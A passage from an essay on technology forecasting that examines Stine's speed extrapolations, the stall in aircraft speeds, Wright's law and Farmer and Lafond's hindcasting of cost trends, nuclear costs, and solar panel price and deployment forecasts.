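Stine's essay contains both the successful forecast and a badly wrong one, drawn from the same curve. The curve bent upwards even on a logarithmic axis, which meant that speed was growing faster than exponentially. Stine concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982", and he worried that the date might be too conservative.

The conclusion follows if the doubling time keeps shrinking. If speed doubles in ten years, then in five, then in two and a half, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. The simplest curve of this kind, starting from orbital speed in 1961 and becoming infinite in 1982, is

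v(t) = 28,000 × 21 / (1982 − t) km/h.

The curve gives a speed of 56,000 km/h in mid-1971 and passes the speed of light about five hours before it ends. Stine had no idea how vehicles would reach these speeds, but he took the curve as evidence that a major scientific breakthrough was coming.

Stine drew similar conclusions from other trends, predicting that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun produces, and that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, gives Stine some credit for including computers on his list. He was right that they would improve enormously, but he thought that by 1970 they might have as many circuits as the brain, a number he put at four billion. In 2010 a high-end desktop processor still had less than a third that many transistors.

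In *STINE*, an extract from *The Spike*, Broderick (1997) called these trend curves "totally bogus" because they linked a few quite separate histories. Kelly took the Air Force's success from *The Spike*, which also describes what happened when Stine extended the same kind of curve. Kelly's post mentions only the success, which is selection on the outcome. Broderick (1996) recalled that when he asked Stine about the failed predictions, Stine did not retract them and answered with the title of his sequel, "Science Fiction Is STILL Too Conservative". The sequel, published in 1986, left out the most extreme predictions.

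### Supersonic airliners

More cautious forecasters also expected speeds to keep rising. In *Trends in Commercial Air Transport*, a Boeing paper, Goodmanson and Romberg (1962) predicted that supersonic aircraft would probably carry most long-haul traffic. They argued that past technical progress should guide any estimate of the future. They noted that aircraft had gone from wood and fabric to aluminium in thirty years, and that steel might come next.

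Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971. The British and French Concorde flew at about 2,200 km/h and entered airline service in 1976, but airlines bought only a few and retired them in 2003. Airliners then went back to roughly the speeds of the early 1960s. The Chicago Boyz blog post *Stalling Progress in Aviation* puts these at 500 to 550 knots, or about 930 to 1,020 km/h, and says that airlines fly slower than their aircraft could to save fuel.

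Goodmanson and Romberg listed economics and sonic boom (the loud noise a supersonic aircraft makes along its path) among the problems to solve. They identified the main obstacles but still got the forecast wrong, as Gelsinger did with heat and clock speeds.

### Why speeds stopped rising

Propellers caused the earlier slowdown. *Innovation in Civil Jet Aviation* (2006) explains that a propeller loses efficiency when its tips approach the speed of sound, and that its thrust falls as the aircraft goes faster. Jet engines removed those limits, which is why records rose so quickly after 1953.

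The next limits were harder to escape. At a given height, drag grows roughly with the square of speed, so doubling the speed takes about four times the thrust and eight times the power. Near the speed of sound, drag rises even faster. Climbing into thinner air reduces drag, but the wings and engines need air too.

Heat is a further problem. Air that a fast aircraft brings to a stop against its nose reaches a temperature of about

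T × (1 + 0.2M²),

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvins and M is the Mach number, the aircraft's speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. In high-altitude air at −56 °C, this gives about 120 °C at Mach 2, 335 °C at Mach 3 and 1,500 °C at Mach 6. Concorde's designers could use aluminium at Mach 2, but the SR-71, which flew above Mach 3, needed titanium.

An uncrewed experimental jet, the X-43A, flew faster than the SR-71 in 2004, reaching 10,870 km/h. The record for crewed jets stopped rising partly because few customers wanted to pay for more speed. In the early 1960s, AIA's magazine published a prediction that the then-current intercontinental bomber would be the last large military aircraft built in quantity, as missiles took over its job.

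Airlines also gained less from each doubling of speed. A flight of 5,400 km takes six hours at 900 km/h. Doubling the speed saves three hours, doubling it again saves an hour and a half, and a third doubling saves only 45 minutes. Faster aircraft also don't shorten the trips to and from the airport. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise, which ruled out many of the routes where even the first doubling might have been profitable.

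### Telling aircraft from chips in 1960

The speed records were most misleading in 1960. They had doubled in the six years to December 1959, and at that pace the jet record would have reached about 16,500 km/h by July 1976, almost five times the actual figure. Nobody could yet compare this with a trend in chips, because integrated circuits had only just been invented. In 1961, Stine wrote that the number of circuits in computers was rising on the same "familiar trend curve" as speed.

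Better curve fitting would probably not have solved the problem. Murthy and Staib (1984), in *Forecasting maximum speed of aeroplanes*, were still comparing eight models after the record had stood for eight years. Inman, Anderson and Harmon, in *U.S. Fighter Jet Introductions from 1944 to 1982*, ran a hindcast that used fighters introduced between 1944 and 1960 to predict when later ones would first fly. Their newer method did better than ordinary regression, but it dates from 2001, and predicting when a fighter will appear is different from predicting that speeds will stop rising.

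A forecaster in 1960 had good physical and commercial reasons to doubt that aircraft would keep getting faster. Engineers understood drag and heating, the industry expected missiles to replace bombers, and the Air University Quarterly Review (1960) carried an article on sonic booms. But none of this showed when speeds would stop rising, and engineers had already overcome the limits of the propeller.

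The case for chips was newer and weaker. According to Kelly, Moore was in the audience at a 1960 conference when the engineer Doug Engelbart said that circuits might improve as they shrank. Engelbart had got the idea from testing model aircraft in wind tunnels. Mead's calculations came only in 1967, and Kelly's argument about working at very small scales dates from 2009, when the results were already known.

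Moore did draw a similar distinction within his own industry in 1975. He extrapolated the size of silicon wafers, which had been growing as fast as the number of components on a chip, and got a diameter of nearly two metres by 2000. He presented the result to show how ridiculous such extrapolation could be. Manufacturers reached 30 centimetres.

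## Cost trends in 66 technologies, tested by hindcasting

The trends in chips and aircraft are among the best known in technology, and people write about them because of how they turned out. To find out how often trends last, researchers have to apply one forecasting method to many technologies, including dull ones, and measure its errors. Hardly anyone published forecasts for the price of aniline or titanium, so J. Doyne Farmer of the University of Oxford and various colleagues have used hindcasts. In a hindcast, a researcher picks a past year, fits a trend using only the data up to that year, extends it, and compares the result with what happened next.

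### Wright's law

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright showed that aeroplanes became cheaper to build as the number already built rose. This is the experience curve that Rhines plotted for switches. Economists also call it Wright's law and usually write it as

c = c₁ × Q^(−w).

Here c is the cost of one unit, c₁ is the cost of the first unit, Q is cumulative production (the number of units ever made), and w sets how quickly costs fall. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.32, a doubling cuts the cost by 20%, so if the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the 1,024th about $11.

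Wright's own, narrower claim concerned the average labour cost of all the aircraft built so far, according to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, adds that Wright offered three explanations and was careful not to call his result a learning curve. Later researchers applied the relation to whole industries, often using prices because they could not get cost data.

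Early studies estimated that costs fall by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, think that figure almost certainly reflects a biased choice of examples. Their estimates range from 5% for wind turbines to 86% for cars, with transistors at 44% and milk at 83%. Cumulative milk production was growing by only 0.7% a year, however, so the doubling needed for that 83% fall would take about a century.

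### Why time fits almost as well

The simplest rival to Wright's law ignores production and makes cost fall by a fixed percentage each year:

c = c₀ × e^(μt),

where c₀ is the cost at the start, t is the number of years since then, and μ is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost, which is negative when costs fall. Researchers in this field call this relation Moore's law, which gives the name yet another meaning. "Time trend" is less confusing.

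The two rules have very different policy implications. If Wright's law describes a cause, a government can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it, but if only time matters, it can wait for the cost to fall. As with chips, the data can rarely show which rule is right because, as Sahal pointed out in 1979, Wright's law also produces a time trend when cumulative production grows exponentially. If production follows Q = Q₀ × e^(rt), Wright's law makes cost proportional to e^(−wrt), which is a time trend with μ = −wr. For transistors, Lafond and colleagues estimated w at 0.849 and r at 0.582. Their product is 0.494, close to the 0.498 by which the logarithm of the cost actually fell each year.

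Wright's law and the time trend give different forecasts only when growth in production changes. For example, if a product's cumulative production doubles every five years and its cost falls 20% with each doubling, its cost falls 4.4% a year. If annual output then stops growing, the next three doublings of cumulative production take about seven, fourteen and twenty-nine years. Over those fifty years, cost falls by 49% under Wright's law and by 89% under the time trend.

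Such breaks are hard to find in the data, partly because adding up production smooths out yearly swings in output. Lafond and colleagues derived an approximate formula for this effect. If output grows by about 10% a year, give or take 10 percentage points, the growth of cumulative production varies by only about 2 points. An industry's output can therefore fluctuate widely for several years while its cumulative production still grows smoothly.

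War production offers a better test, since the armed forces decide how much to order for reasons other than price. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, describe a study of the Second World War which found that higher demand lowered costs, as Wright's law implies, and that the two rules predicted costs about equally well. Baumgärtner and Farmer regard the choice between the rules as open. They also calculate that solar and wind power would supply all useful energy by around 2036 if they kept growing at current rates. Since growth must slow before then, the two rules will start to give different forecasts.

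### The first large comparisons

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues ran hindcasts on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They compared six rules, including Wright's law, the time trend, and a rule that uses annual instead of cumulative production to represent the savings from running bigger factories.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with the time trend close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues removed it from the final comparison. Because cumulative production and time rise together, fitting the rule to past data can't separate their effects. Wrong estimates of those effects can still match past costs but produce bad forecasts.

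Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting rules. Beer, sodium and aluminium were among the easiest to predict because their costs changed slowly, falling by less than 4% a year.

The test also favored Wright's law by using data that no real forecaster would have. Using Wright's law to forecast 1990 costs from 1980 requires production figures for the 1980s, and the researchers supplied the true ones. Lafond and colleagues did the same in their test of 51 technologies, where Wright's law was again only slightly more accurate than the time trend. The two rules' errors were usually in the same direction and of similar size. A forecaster who also had to guess future production might well have done better with the time trend.

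### A random walk with drift

Nagy and colleagues compared the rules with one another, but they did not test a way to say how wrong a particular forecast was likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, set out to provide one for the time trend, and Lafond and colleagues later extended it to Wright's law. Farmer and Lafond treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

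y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t).

Here y(t) is the natural logarithm of cost in year t, μ is the drift (the average yearly change), and n(t) is a random shock with an average of zero.

A shock to cost is temporary in an ordinary fitted trend line, so the forecast returns to the line, but it is permanent in a random walk. Suppose a product's trend line is at $100 and falls 10% a year, but the product costs $130. The fitted line forecasts $90 for next year, while the random walk applies the same 10% fall to the actual cost and forecasts $117. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

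Farmer and Lafond estimated the drift from the latest five yearly changes, which takes six years of data. The average of those changes depends only on the first and last of the six costs, because the ones in between cancel out. They then forecast every later year in the series, moved forward one year and repeated the procedure. This gave 8,212 hindcasts, of which 6,391 were for 20 years ahead or less. Five changes are very few, but they chose that number to get as many tests as possible, not to get the best forecasts.

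### How wide the errors should be

A forecast from this model can fail in two ways. Shocks accumulate after the forecast, and the estimated drift may have been wrong from the start. If the shocks are independent and follow a bell curve, the error in log cost has a standard deviation of

K × √(t + t²/m).

K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, t is now the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term under the root comes from future shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, which has a standard error of K/√m and is multiplied by t because the forecast applies the drift every year. The two terms are equal when t equals m. With five past changes, error in the drift adds more uncertainty than future shocks to any forecast of more than five years.

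As an example, take a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15, the values that Farmer and Lafond estimated for solar panels from 33 yearly changes. After ten years the expected change in log cost is −1, and e^(−1) is 0.37, so the median forecast is 37% of the starting cost. The standard deviation is

0.15 × √(10 + 100/33) = 0.54.

The one-standard-deviation range is e^(−1.54) to e^(−0.46), or 21% to 63% of the starting cost. The table shows how the range widens if the forecaster has data on only five changes.

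| Past yearly changes used (m) | Standard deviation of log cost | Range that should contain the result about 68% of the time | Chance that cost is higher after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 0.54 | 21% to 63% of starting cost | 3% |
| 5 | 0.82 | 16% to 84% of starting cost | 11% |

Both rows apply to a forecaster who knows K. Someone who also has to estimate K from five changes should allow for an even wider range.

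The actual errors were larger, with a mean square about twice what the formula implies. Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference to autocorrelation, the tendency of an unusually good or bad year to be followed by another of the same kind. They added a parameter for it, and a value of 0.63 matched the errors well for nearly all forecast horizons up to 20 years. In the example with 33 changes, this correction widens the range to between 18% and 76%.

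However, Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it fitted the errors. When they estimated the parameter from the individual cost series, the average was only about 0.25, and that value predicted errors that were too small. They reasonably point out that they fitted just one number to more than 6,000 forecasts. The model successfully predicts how errors grow over time, but its match to their overall size is partly due to this fitting.

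Fast trends were less certain than slow ones. On average, K rose by about 0.08 for every extra 0.10 in the yearly rate of improvement. A product whose cost halves every year or two therefore needs a much wider forecast range than solar panels do, even if its chart looks just as straight.

### When the drift changes

The formula also assumes that the drift is constant. Farmer and Lafond found some support for this: as they used more past data, up to 16 yearly changes, errors shrank by about as much as expected if old data remain relevant. They acknowledge that some series contain clear breaks, which are included in their error figures but not explained by their model.

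A break in a cost trend can develop slowly, as it did in wind power. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the investment cost into the turbine and everything else, such as installation. The turbine has become about 4% cheaper a year since 1980, but the rest has not become cheaper in almost three decades. They suggest that bigger turbines are harder to install, which cancels out the savings from builders' experience.

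Suppose a turbine costs $60 and its installation costs $40. If the turbine gets 4% cheaper each year and the installation cost stays the same, the total falls by 2.4% in the first year. A trend line at that rate reaches $38 after forty years, which is less than the installation alone. The actual total would be $52, because the decline slows as installation becomes most of the cost.

### Where the forecasts came from

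The test was narrower than one might assume from its 6,391 hindcasts, because a long series allows many more forecasts than a short one. Readers can calculate each technology's share of the hindcasts from Farmer and Lafond's list of series lengths.

| Technology | Years of data | Hindcasts up to 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Milk | 79 | 1,270 |
| Primary aluminium | 40 | 490 |
| Primary magnesium | 40 | 490 |
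| Transistors | 38 | 450 |
| DRAM | 37 | 430 |
| Solar panels | 34 | 370 |
| The other 47 | 8 to 26 | 2,891 |

Six technologies supplied more than half of the forecasts. Only nine technologies had enough data for even one forecast 20 years ahead, and milk accounted for 54 of the 121 forecasts at that distance. The forecasts also overlap, since one made in 1970 for 1985 shares most of its period with one made in 1971 for 1986. To account for the overlap, Farmer and Lafond simulated thousands of artificial datasets with the same structure and measured how much the errors would vary by chance. They also gave every technology equal weight and report that the results were qualitatively the same, but neither step adds evidence about long forecasts.

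In the longest-range forecasts, progress was slightly slower than the model had predicted, though up to 11 years ahead the difference could easily have been due to chance. By contrast, *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review, describes a test on six energy technologies in which both experts and statistical models tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred. Whether trend forecasts look too optimistic or too pessimistic evidently depends on the technologies sampled.

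### The 13 technologies left out

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies but tested only 53. They removed the other 13 because their full records showed no statistically significant improvement at the 10% level. The 13 included crude oil, petrol, maize, refined sugar, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity. They explained that they were interested in technologies that improve.

That is a sensible subject for a study, but the filter selects on the outcome. Someone forecasting in 1975 could have checked whether a product had improved up to then, but not whether it would show an improvement over a record that ended decades later. Under the same counting rules, the excluded 13 would have added about 1,650 hindcasts, or a quarter more.

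Including the 13 excluded products might not have made the error formula look worse. A random walk can have zero or upward drift, and the model may fit the price of oil quite well. Some of the 13 may also have been improving, since four had 11 years of data or fewer, too little to distinguish a small improvement from noise. The filter casts more doubt on the conclusion that long-term trends "tend to be consistent", because it removes products whose early improvement later disappeared. A better filter would use only the data available on the date of each forecast.

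Farmer and Lafond repeated the analysis 10,000 times, each time with a random half of the technologies, to check whether their results depended on the choice of data. The errors grew in the same way each time the further ahead the forecast was, which is good evidence that a few unusual technologies did not create the pattern. However, every half came from the 53 technologies that had passed the filter, so the check did not cover the excluded ones.

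Hindcasting also cannot show anything about technologies that never entered the database. Farmer and Lafond chose series mainly by availability, and many came from published studies of experience curves, whose authors had a reason to pick products that were getting cheaper. Of the 53 technologies, 39 count as chemicals, a group that includes metals. Many of those series come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, so they end just before the 1973 oil crisis made the raw materials for plastics much more expensive.

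Every hindcast also needs at least seven years of cost data, which rules out products that failed quickly. Nagy and colleagues note that production rarely fell much for any technology in their version of the database. Lafond and colleagues say that theirs probably has "a strong sample bias".

### Nuclear power

Nuclear electricity is the most important of the 13 exclusions, because people at the time expected it to become cheap. According to WISE International's *The vexing history of nuclear reactor costs*, American utilities ordered 240 reactors in about a decade from the late 1960s, after hearing that nuclear power would be "too cheap to meter". *The Economics of Nuclear Reactors* (Cooper, 2009) reports that utilities cancelled half of the reactors ordered in the 1960s and 1970s. The last group they completed cost on average seven times the projection for the first group.

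If Wright's law had held with the classic 20% saving, the hundredth reactor would have cost 77% less than the first. The law may have failed partly because utilities kept ordering larger reactors within a short period, which left builders little time to learn from finished ones.

Critics noticed the problem at the time. Multinational Monitor (1986) put the price of a typical new reactor at $3 billion, compared with $150 million to $200 million in the early 1970s, before adjusting for inflation. It blamed industry and government estimators for confusing "expectation with fact". The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*, published the same year, examined the errors in forecasts made at the start of construction and why builders underestimated how long the work would take.

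Farmer and Lafond use nuclear power as a warning against relying on experts. Citing Cooper, they write that American cost forecasts were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. In his own summary, Cooper makes the narrower claim that projections from the early 2000s, when the industry hoped for a revival, were about a third of what the cost of reactors completed in the 1990s would have suggested. Because this compares new forecasts with old results, it shows that forecasters ignored the record, but not what the new reactors would cost. Cooper was also arguing against building them.

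A trend line might have forecast nuclear costs better than the experts did. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the logarithm of the cost of nuclear electricity rose by 0.13 a year on average. If the rise was fairly steady, their method would have forecast further increases once it had six years of costs. By leaving nuclear power out, they may have excluded a success for their method as well as a failure of nuclear technology. But utilities placed the first large orders before six years of costs existed, and hindcasting cannot test forecasts for a technology that has no record yet.

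The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. A drift of 0.13 over the 20 years in the series implies that costs rose about twelvefold, but Farmer and Lafond describe the general increase as two- or threefold. The drift depends only on the first and last years, so an unusually low first cost or high last cost can exaggerate it.

They also say that nuclear costs have tended to rise worldwide. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* disputes the usual account with data on 349 reactors in seven countries. A researcher adding nuclear power to the database therefore has to choose which country's reactors to include, and should choose before looking at their costs.

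## Solar panels and the forecasts that were too cautious

American utilities ordered nuclear reactors expecting them to become cheap, but the reactors became more expensive. With solar panels, most forecasters made the opposite mistake and expected too little progress. Some forecast cost, usually the price of a panel, while others forecast deployment, the capacity installed each year. Later accounts often treat the two as one, but a forecaster can be nearly right about one and badly wrong about the other.

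### The price of a panel

Solar panels are usually priced per watt of output in full sunlight. In 1956 a watt cost $256, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it cost $0.82, so the price had fallen by a factor of about 2,330 after inflation. Farmer and Lafond, who give these figures, put the average fall since 1980 at about 10% a year, which halves the price roughly every seven years. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the 2023 price at $0.26 in 2020 dollars, or about $0.23 in 2013 dollars.

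The estimated rate of decline depends on the starting year. A steady fall of 10% a year from 1980 to 2013 implies a price of about $22 in 1980, so prices must have fallen by roughly 17% a year between 1956 and 1980. The 1956 price, however, dates from when panels had hardly any market. Their first practical use was on a satellite in 1958.

Panels are only part of the cost of a solar plant. In 2023 they cost $260 per kilowatt, while everything else, such as mounting, wiring, permits and installation, cost $300 to $900. Free panels would therefore have made a plant only 22% to 46% cheaper to build. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that these other costs have fallen about as fast as panel prices since 2000, when the data on them begin.

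### What people could see in 2009

In his 2009 post on The Technium, Kevin Kelly wrote that solar panels had been getting cheaper for two decades, "but not exponentially". But data available at the time showed prices falling by about 10% a year, which is an exponential decline. Kelly was comparing panels with chips, and the technologies on his list of exponential trends all doubled their performance in 8 to 30 months, so he may have missed the exponential trend in solar prices because it was slower.

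He was also writing at a confusing time. In the mid-2000s manufacturers ran short of polysilicon, the purified silicon in most panels, and for several years prices stayed well above the long-run trend. Anyone who looked only at those years would have seen little progress.

Other people at the time made better forecasts. Farmer and Lafond report that a forecast by Nagy and colleagues, which used data only up to 2009, agreed with Farmer and Lafond's own later one. They also mention a survey published in 2008, in which Curtright and colleagues asked experts how likely panels were to cost less than $0.30 a watt in 2030. The experts' answers were broadly comparable with Farmer and Lafond's forecast, which implies a probability of about 75%. The price was already below $0.30 in 2023.

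Baumgärtner and Farmer write that "in hindsight" people could clearly have predicted the fall in solar and wind costs much earlier by extrapolating past trends, and that the few who did received little attention. These earlier forecasts support their view on panel prices.

### The International Energy Agency's projections

The best-known solar forecasts concern deployment. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes an annual *World Energy Outlook* that other modellers rely on heavily. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, compared the outlooks' projections of annual solar installations with actual installations. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth?* (2017), he used the outlooks from 13 of the previous 16 years and concluded that every one since 2002 had assumed the sector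 "would hardly grow or even contract".

On Hoekstra's chart, each projection starts from the latest real figure and then runs almost flat, while the real figures climb steeply. According to ScienceAlert, the agency projected in early 2016 that the world would add 50 gigawatts (GW) of solar a year. The world added 97 GW in 2017. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) found the same pattern in the next outlook, which projected that installations would dip to 90 GW a year before growing again.

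"Hardly grow" here refers to the capacity added each year. If the world has 400 GW of solar panels and adds 100 GW every year, annual installations are flat, but total capacity grows by 25% in the first year and 20% in the second. Creutzig (2017), in *Why solar keeps being underestimated*, describes the IEA's record in milder terms because he looked at total capacity. He found that the IEA had predicted growth of 16% to 32% a year between 1998 and 2010, while actual growth averaged 38%.

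The error was still large, since growth of 19% a year multiplies capacity by 5.7 in ten years and growth of 38% multiplies it by 25. Greenpeace, which had reason to be optimistic about solar power, also forecast too little growth between 2007 and 2010, so hostility to solar power cannot be the whole explanation. Creutzig blames models that represented a mixture of subsidies and rules as a single carbon price, gave too little weight to how costs fall as production increases, and used overly optimistic assumptions about competing technologies.

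Jonathan Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, compared three scenarios in each of the 2017 and 2018 outlooks. In the Current Policies Scenario, support for solar power ends when existing laws expire. In the New Policies Scenario, which Hoekstra plotted, governments renew those laws. In the Sustainable Development Scenario, they adopt stronger ones. Renewing the laws nearly doubled projected annual installations by 2040 in the 2017 outlook and raised them by about half in the 2018 one. Stronger laws roughly doubled them again in both. Koomey inferred that the agency treated policy as the main cause of growth, and perhaps the only one.

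Koomey found this odd because the price of panels has fallen by 20% to 25% with each doubling of cumulative production. If the world had about 400 GW in 2017 and added 100 GW a year for two decades, total capacity would grow sixfold, or 2.6 doublings, and panels would become about half as expensive. He asked why nobody would then buy more of them. He suspected that the model contained arbitrary limits on wind and solar power. He and his colleagues had once found three layers of such limits in an American government model, and these held back wind power even under high carbon taxes.

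### Whether a scenario can be wrong

Defenders of the outlooks usually argue that a scenario is not a forecast. The New Policies Scenario describes what would happen if governments kept roughly their existing policies. If governments then do more, the scenario has not failed, because its condition did not hold.

The IEA made a broader case against extrapolation in 2019, in *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* Annual installations had been growing by 27% a year. At that rate, they would pass 200 GW in 2020 and 2,100 GW in 2030, more than six times the capacity of all power plants built worldwide in 2015. The existing goals of the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and India together required only about 70 GW a year.

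The article also argues that low costs do not guarantee deployment. Electricity from new onshore wind farms was about 30% cheaper than solar electricity in 2017 and still getting cheaper, yet annual wind installations had dropped from 65 GW in 2015 to 44 GW. Solar electricity also becomes less valuable as its share grows, because all the panels generate at the same time of day. These points are a fair answer to Koomey, who assumed that cheaper panels would sell in larger numbers.

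However, the article's own figures show why a constant-policy scenario was a poor guide to the future. In 2008 China set a 2020 solar target of 1.8 GW, then raised it several times, and had reached 105 GW by the end of 2016. A scenario that keeps policy fixed leaves out these increases, which were one of the most regular features of the record. Many readers used the scenario as a forecast, and so were in effect predicting that governments would stop raising their targets.

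The agency counted almost 135 GW of capacity added worldwide in 2020. BloombergNEF, a research company, counted 141 GW, according to PV Tech's *IEA upgrades renewables forecast as solar PV continues to break new records*.

| Projection of annual solar installations | Projected for 2020 | Actual, by the IEA's count |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, early 2016 | 50 GW | Almost 135 GW |
| New Policies Scenario, 2018 | About 100 GW | Almost 135 GW |
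| 27% annual growth continued from 2017 | 200 GW | Almost 135 GW |

The exponential line was too high by almost half, a larger error than the 2018 scenario's. Hoekstra's chart omits this line, so a reader can easily conclude that extrapolation would have been right every year.

The agency also publishes market forecasts for the next few years, and the defence that scenarios are not forecasts does not apply to them. PV Tech complained in *Is the IEA continuing to downplay global solar growth?* (2019) that these had also been far too low. Evans (2021) reported in *‘Exceptional new normal’* that the agency had raised its forecast for wind and solar growth by 25% in six months.

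In 2025, by contrast, the IEA slightly lowered its outlook for renewable power (*Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV*). It cut expected growth in the United States by almost half, mainly because the government was ending tax incentives early. It also lowered its forecast for China, which had replaced fixed prices with auctions. These cuts fit the agency's view that deployment depends on policy.

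Even so, the agency expected the world to add 4,600 GW of renewable capacity by 2030, about 80% of it solar. That is about 740 GW of solar power a year over five years, more than seven times the level in the 2018 scenario. Continued growth of 27% a year from 2017 would mean an average of about 1,400 GW a year from 2026 to 2030, about twice the agency's latest forecast. If that forecast is right, the 2018 scenario will have been wrong by a much larger factor than the exponential projection.

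### Experts against models

Critics chose solar power as an example because the forecasts had been so poor. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) ran a broader test, of cost forecasts, in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They compared expert surveys with simple statistical models for six technologies, which CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists as nuclear electricity, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two types of electrolyser (a machine that makes hydrogen from water).

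In the surveys, carried out between 2007 and 2016, researchers had asked experts for a best estimate and a range of possible future costs. Meng and colleagues then ran hindcasts with four models, some based on Wright's law and the others on time trends. They compared the experts' and models' forecasts, made at most ten years ahead, with actual costs in 2019.

Each forecast had a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the real cost nine times out of ten. The models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC. The models' middle estimates were also closer to the real cost for five of the six technologies. But both methods were too pessimistic, and their middle estimates were above the real cost in five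 of the six cases.

Meng and colleagues think the models missed a change across the whole energy sector, as new policies and market forces made costs fall faster than before. That is plausible, but it also means the six technologies are not independent tests. Governments supported several of them at the same time and for the same reasons, so one wave of support could have made most of the cost forecasts too high. Since long-range forecasts in Farmer and Lafond's much broader sample tended to be slightly too low, the solar record is weak evidence that trend forecasts are generally too cautious.

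The experts' narrow ranges are a more common problem. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021), co-written by the hindsight researcher Baruch Fischhoff, reports that reviews of past technology forecasts often find experts seriously overconfident. Experts may also avoid forecasts that sound extreme. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that they "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% price fall in ten years.

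Experts may do better when researchers ask them different questions. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method from Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts to rate how complex a technology's design is and how much it has to be customised. They then estimated future costs from how quickly the costs of similarly rated technologies had fallen. In a test on onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power (which uses mirrors to collect heat), the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. But those costs were already known at the time of the test, and experts who know that solar panels became cheap may rate their design as simpler than they would have in 1990.

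### A forecast from 2013

Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar panels is a better test, because they published it in 2015 and its target date is 2030. They fitted a random walk with drift to prices up to 2013. The table gives their forecast and the actual price, both in 2013 dollars.

| Year | Median forecast | Range that should contain the price about 68% of the time | Actual price |
|---|---|---|---|
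| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.15 to $0.62 | About $0.23 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.05 to $0.42 | |

The actual price in 2023 was about 22% below the median and well inside the range. It had fallen by about 12% a year since 2013, slightly faster than before. It now has to fall by only about 6% a year to reach the 2030 median. The forecast has done well so far. However, a price is likely to fall within a range as wide as $0.15 to $0.62, and the two prices come from different datasets.

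The forecast also implies that in 2013 there was about a 36% chance that the 2023 price would be as low as it turned out to be, or lower. The chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 was about 5%. There was therefore good evidence in 2013 that panels would very probably get cheaper, but anyone who now says the price was bound to reach $0.23 by 2023 is giving that outcome nearly three times the probability that the model did.

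### Whether cheap solar was inevitable

A trend can be predictable without being inevitable. The trend in panel prices depended on political decisions, but a forecaster who didn't know this could still have extrapolated prices correctly, as long as governments kept making those decisions.

One of the most important of these decisions was Germany's feed-in tariff, a law of 2000 that paid owners of solar panels a fixed, above-market price for their electricity for twenty years. Creutzig says that this law and California's renewable energy requirements made solar power grow much faster than people had expected. Chinese manufacturers expanded by exporting panels to Europe, and then China itself became the largest market. It accounted for 75% of the growth in annual installations in the five years to 2017.

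How much this support affected prices depends on whether Wright's law describes a cause. Suppose it does, and that the price falls by about 23% with each doubling of installed capacity, as Creutzig estimates. If capacity grows by 38% a year, as it did between 1998 and 2010, the price falls to 30% of its starting level in ten years. If capacity grows by 19% a year, the price falls to only 52%, so panels end up costing about 75% more than with the faster growth.

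In the slower case, the price still falls by about 6% a year, compared with 11%, and both price records form straight lines on a logarithmic axis. A historian in that world could have drawn an equally smooth chart and also called its slope inevitable. This example is only illustrative, because nobody knows how much deployment would have slowed without subsidies, and researchers estimated the 23% from the same history it is meant to explain.

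German demand, driven by subsidies, probably contributed to the polysilicon shortage, so panels might have been cheaper for a few years in the mid-2000s without the subsidies. High prices then encouraged companies to build more polysilicon plants, and the shortage ended. Polysilicon became expensive again in 2021, and panel prices rose slightly. Gambhir warned that panel prices might eventually reach a floor, but by 2023 they were falling again.

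The IEA describes a cycle in China in which policy support lowered costs and lower costs encouraged more support. Forecasts of cheaper panels may have helped to justify the subsidies, which would make the forecasts partly self-fulfilling. We also can't measure the effect of German or Chinese support by assuming that nothing would have replaced it, since another government might have stepped in later, once panels had become cheaper for other reasons.

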